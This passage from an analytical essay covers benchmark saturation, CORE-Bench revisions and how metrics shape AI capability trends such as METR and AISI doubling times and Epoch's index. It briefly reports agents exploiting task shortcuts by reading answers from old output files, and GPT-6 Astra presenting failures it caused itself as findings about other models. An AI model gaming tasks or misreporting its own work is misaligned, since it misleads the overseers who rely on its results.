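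A designer can also refine the old set. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which Epoch AI describes as a response to saturation, has 2,500 expert-level questions. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. Refinement is a good choice when faulty questions have kept top scores artificially low. Testers can reuse models' stored answers to unchanged questions but need new answers to edited ones. Refinement alone doesn't add harder questions, so agents that answer all the sound questions correctly will still tie.

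### Keeping a saturated benchmark for other measurements

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers often retire benchmarks too early. Its example is CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data of a published paper and has to reproduce its results. After agents nearly reached the maximum score, the researchers studied six other qualities.

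| Quality | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Validity of the tasks | 15 tasks had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts |
| Performance in other fields | The top five of 12 agents remained statistically tied on 19 new tasks |
| Efficiency | GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high effort, with the same accuracy |
| Reliability | Agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32% |
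| Model and scaffold | GPT-5.4 at medium effort passed 51% of tasks in one scaffold and 95% in another |
| Help to people | Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long |

The faults in the tasks were hard to find earlier because weaker agents didn't get far enough to encounter them. Some tasks, for example, let an agent read the answer from an old output file without running the code. Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The best agent passed every task in the new version, so the shortcuts were not the only cause of the saturation.

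In the scaffold comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 82.1% of the 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of them. Counting its best result across three scaffolds for each task would have raised its score to 100%. A user could get that score only by knowing in advance which scaffold would work for each task. Some of the difference may also be luck, since the model had only one run per task in each scaffold.

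The agents' confidence was too low on average, and it distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones no better than chance, so it would not help a person decide which answers to check. Confidence fell when commands failed, although failed commands were unrelated to the final result. These findings come from five agents, all built from OpenAI models in the same scaffold.

To measure how much an agent helps people, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Only five sessions reached the three-hour limit, all of them without an agent, so the real time saving was probably larger than the estimate. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work itself. The study measured speed but not whether the final answers were right, and its participants were experienced researchers. The papers also came from outside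 CORE-Bench, so this result supports studying people and agents together more than keeping the old tasks.

Measurements of cost and reliability help people choose between agents that can already do the work. They don't extend the scale upward, because a much more capable model would still score about 100% on CORE-Bench v1.1. Nadgir and colleagues accept that harder successors may be useful to model developers, who want to compare accuracy. A benchmark team can keep the old tasks as a cheap way to measure cost and consistency, and add harder ones to measure new ability.

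## Reading capability trends from continuous scores

With all models on one scale, a researcher can plot each model's score against its release date to see how fast agents are improving. The shape of the plot depends on the metric as well as the agents, so the same steady progress can look like a plateau, a sudden leap or exponential growth.

### How the metric shapes the curve

If an agent must complete 20 steps in a row, completes each one independently with probability p, and has its run end at the first failure, it finishes the task with probability p²⁰. It has a 50% chance of finishing a task that is log 0.5 / log p steps long. The table applies these formulas to four successive versions of an agent.

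| Success per step | Average steps completed | Full success on 20 steps | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.2% | 3.1 steps |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12.2% | 6.6 steps |
| 97% | 14.8 | 54.4% | 22.8 steps |
| 99% | 18.0 | 81.8% | 69.0 steps |

The per-step success rate rises by 10 percentage points, then 7, then 2, so progress seems to be slowing. The full-task success rate starts near zero and rises by 42 points between the second version and the third. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time doubles, then more than triples, then triples again.

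If an agent has the same small chance of failing at each step, halving that chance roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. So if developers halved their agents' error rate at regular intervals, the time horizon would double at about the same intervals. This model is crude, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives it some support, reporting that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

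The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about *emergent abilities*, skills that small language models seem to lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some of these jumps come from the metric. Exact-match scoring of a sum gives credit only if every digit is right, just as the 20-step task gives credit only if every step succeeds. When they scored arithmetic answers by how close they were to the correct string, the jump became a smooth improvement.

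Schaeffer and colleagues explain how a jump can occur without a sudden change in the model, but full success may still be what matters to users. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and the rise from 12% to 54% is a real change for someone who needs a finished task.

Later evidence from agents supports both points. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, the step count showed 18 months of progress that a pass/fail score would have missed, but it was little help in predicting the first full completions. An agent that fails one real step may well fail the next for the same reason, so p²⁰ is more useful for explaining the shape of the curve than for predicting when agents will first complete every step.

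A difficulty ladder smooths the curve even under pass/fail scoring. If a third of a benchmark's tasks have 5 steps, a third have 20 and a third have 80, the four versions in the table would pass 11%, 24%, 50% and 74% of the tasks. The pass rate for each group still jumps, but the jumps come at different times.

### Current estimates of the pace

METR calculates a doubling time in two stages, as Jonas Moss explains in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). It first estimates each model's horizon h, then fits a straight line to the logarithms:

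log₂ h = a + t / D,

where t is the model's release date in months, D is the doubling time and a sets the starting level. METR's estimate of D was about 7 months in March 2025 and METR put it at 131 days, or 4.3 months, in January 2026. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues lowered it to 3.6 months.

For cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate covers models since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they reflected a faster trend or an isolated jump. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the suite could hardly measure how far above the trends they were.

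Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. A five-point gain would take about four months at the average rate.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. Each model designs experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and interprets the results, while the same coding agent carries out the work for every model. Results are reported as a *compute multiplier*, which is 2 for a model that reaches an expert's score with half the expert's experimental compute. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models,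 the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025.

| Measure | What it tracks | Published | Rate | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Length of software task done half the time | March 2025 | Doubles in 7 months | 3.3× |
| METR | The same | January 2026 | Doubles in 4.3 months | 6.9× |
| METR | The same, with longer tasks | November 2026 | Doubles in 3.6 months | 10× |
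| AISI | Length of cyber task done 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens | November 2025 | Doubles in 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI | The same | February 2026 | Doubles in 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Epoch index | Combined score on many benchmarks | September 2026 | 14 points a year | No fixed multiple |
| TasteVal | Experimental computing needed to match an expert | October 2026 | Doubles in 3.0 months | 16× |

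### Why the rates are not comparable

Progress at choosing experiments and progress at cyber tasks are measured in different units, so the last column does not show that models are improving almost three times as fast at the first. A doubled horizon means tasks twice as long, a doubled multiplier means half the computing for the same result, and there is no way to convert one into the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. Calling a model a big leap or a small step requires a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and according to Lewis, no such scale exists for capability.

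This is a strong objection to ranking the rates in the table, but it matters less to someone with a practical use for one of the units. For example, a manager who wants to delegate week-long projects cares when the horizon reaches a week, whether or not each doubling was equally hard to achieve.

Success rates of 50% and 80% give the same doubling time if the slope of agents' success curves doesn't change, because the 80% horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. AISI's November 2025 estimate was 8 months at both rates. To compare its results with METR's, AISI recalculated METR's trend at 80% success for models since late 2024 and got 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. Both figures are close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, although the two organisations use different tasks and budgets.

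Gains on the Epoch index can also be converted to doublings of METR's horizon, since five points once corresponded to roughly one doubling. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's January figure. But the match is weak confirmation, because the conversion rate came from comparing the index with METR's horizons.

Whether a capability trend shows acceleration can depend on the metric. In TasteVal, the doubling time of the compute multiplier fell from 14 months before December 2025 to 3.0 months afterwards. When Sherburn used the models' final normalized performance instead, the trend had no break and a doubling time of 14.6 months.

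An invented example shows how the two metrics can diverge. Suppose an expert scores 0.40 after 10 hours of computing, 0.50 after 20 and 0.55 after 40. Three successive models each use 40 hours and also score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55. By final score, the second gain is half as large as the first. But the expert needed 10, 20 and 40 hours to reach those scores, and dividing by the models' 40 hours gives multipliers of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which double with each release. Where extra computing adds little to the score, a small gain in score corresponds to a large increase in computing.

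Sherburn's multiplier is the more relevant number for forecasting AI research, because choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more computing power. It isn't evidence that the quality of models' final results has been improving faster. The faster doubling time is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the multiplier could have grown anywhere from 4-fold to 59-fold over the ten months to October 2026.

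### What can imitate acceleration

The drop in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 4.3 overstates the speed-up, because the 7-month figure covers models from 2019 to 2025 while the 4.3-month figure starts in 2023. METR's January 2026 comparison lets readers separate the effect of the period from the effect of the new tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
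|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, growth is faster in more recent periods, which is evidence of acceleration on a fixed set of tasks. Across the columns, the new task mix alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, about as much as starting in 2023 instead of 2019 did.

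For example, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about two years apart. On METR's old tasks, their horizons were 8.5 and 289 minutes, which implies that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. On the new tasks, they were 3.6 and 320 minutes, which implies doubling every 3.7 months. Neither model had changed, and almost nine-tenths of the apparent acceleration came from the lower estimate for GPT-4. METR considers the new suite an improvement, so the faster rate may be the better estimate, but a trend line that mixes old and new versions of a suite can bend just because the tasks changed.

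An uneven scale can have a similar effect. Human time is a poor guide to AI difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody knows how the two are related beyond 30 hours. Suppose each new model is one logit stronger than the last, 5-hour tasks are three logits harder than 30-minute tasks, and 50-hour tasks are one logit harder than 5-hour tasks. The horizon would take three releases to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours and one more to reach 50 hours, even though ability rose steadily.

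Nguyen and Fithian propose a plot that would reveal uneven spacing between rungs. It shows each model's chance of success by release date, with one curve for each of several task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If two curves nearly coincide, as those for 4 and 15 minutes do, a model needs little improvement to move its horizon from one length to the other, and less than it needs for an equal jump elsewhere. The plot can reveal uneven spacing only at lengths for which the suite has tasks, so it can't show what happens beyond the top rung.

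Token budgets also affect measured horizons. When AISI raised its token limit twentyfold, the best models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. If a tester made the same change between two model releases, an equally able new model would appear to have gained almost three doublings, or 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

Refitting an index can change the scores of models already on it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra's Epoch score as 166, whereas Epoch's November newsletter gave it as 169. The difference equals two and a half months of average progress. Comparing Fable 5.2's score of 174 with the older figure of 166 would show a lead of eight points instead of five.

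### How well the trends hold up

In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 re-analysis, METR's doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error shared by every horizon raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. Even an error in only the newest models' horizons has a limited effect on a long trend. If horizons grow from 5 minutes to 40 hours in three years, they double 8.9 times, or once every 4.0 months. If the correct final horizon is 20 hours, they double 7.9 times, or once every 4.6 months.

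The same error distorts a short trend much more. Suppose horizons grow from 5 hours to 40 in one year, again doubling every 4 months. If the true final value is 20 hours, the doubling time is 6 months, and if it is 80 hours, the doubling time is 3 months. Recent acceleration is therefore harder to establish than long-run growth, especially because the newest models' horizons depend on the longest tasks, which few people have completed under timed conditions.

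The regularisation mistake that METR (2026) corrected is a real example of this kind of error, since it affected recent models more than earlier ones. The largest correction was a 20% cut, or about a third of a doubling. In the one-year example, it would lengthen the doubling time from 4.0 months to 4.5.

AISI checked whether its cyber trend depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check doesn't cover errors in the tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and for nearly two-thirds of the suite, AISI relies on experts' time estimates instead of measured times.

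A good fit to past data is also weak evidence of which curve will continue. Moss fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data. They fitted about equally well and agreed on the past, but their predictions diverged strongly. For example, a 5-hour horizon that doubles every 4 months reaches 40 hours after one year and 320 hours after two. If each doubling after the first instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 53 hours after one year, a difference well within METR's usual confidence intervals, but about 2,090 hours after two.

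Forecasts provide a harder test. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was about 40. Cotra explains in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that the forecast was higher to allow for recent acceleration.

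By November, METR estimated the strongest agents' time horizon at about a working week, near the top of Cotra's range. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes for 12 months gives 17 hours with a 7-month doubling time, 37 hours with 4.3 months and 54 hours with 3.6. The result clearly fits the two faster rates better than the 7-month rate from 2025. It isn't enough to tell 4.3 months from 3.6, because the horizon is so uncertain and because METR changed the tasks again.

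Other measures also show acceleration, but mostly in similar work. Epoch AI found it on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would have been hard to detect.

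### Trends in open-ended work

Epoch tested models on its own staff's work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results with the criteria Epoch applies to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

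Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of their runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the criteria may not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier ones.

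In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

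The choice of metric matters here as much as on the 20-step task. Both leaders score zero when judged by whether they can replace an employee on a task, but the graded score separates them by 17 points. If the two rounds are comparable, the graded score also suggests that the best Claude model improved a great deal within weeks while OpenAI's best model stayed level.

Scores on Epoch's tasks may understate progress because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed basic chart-making after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that work. If the task had stayed in the set, at least one model would have had a success.

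An index can hide large differences even among the fields it covers. Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. At the average rate of 14 points a year, Astra's six-point difference between the two fields equals about five months of progress. Two models with the same index can therefore be months of progress apart on the work a particular user needs.

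Results on research judgment differ more between benchmarks. Opus 5.5 outperformed the best experts in TasteVal, which scores the choice of experiment by a measured result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was probably better than chance and almost certainly worse than other researchers.

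The TASTE labels come from researchers who discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence. Agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary set of proposals, for people as well as models. Models might also have good reasons to disagree with experts, but a score based on agreement would count those disagreements as errors. These results are therefore better evidence of how well models predict expert opinion than of whether their preferred research would succeed.

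The trend would still be a good guide to the pace of progress on open-ended work if models were worse at it by a constant factor, because the doubling time would be the same. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. By Naam's calculation, the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This record covers only four months at one company, and employees may have given models harder tasks as the models improved. To measure the trend in real work properly, a company would have to keep a fixed sample of its own tasks and give it to each new model under the same budget and acceptance standard.
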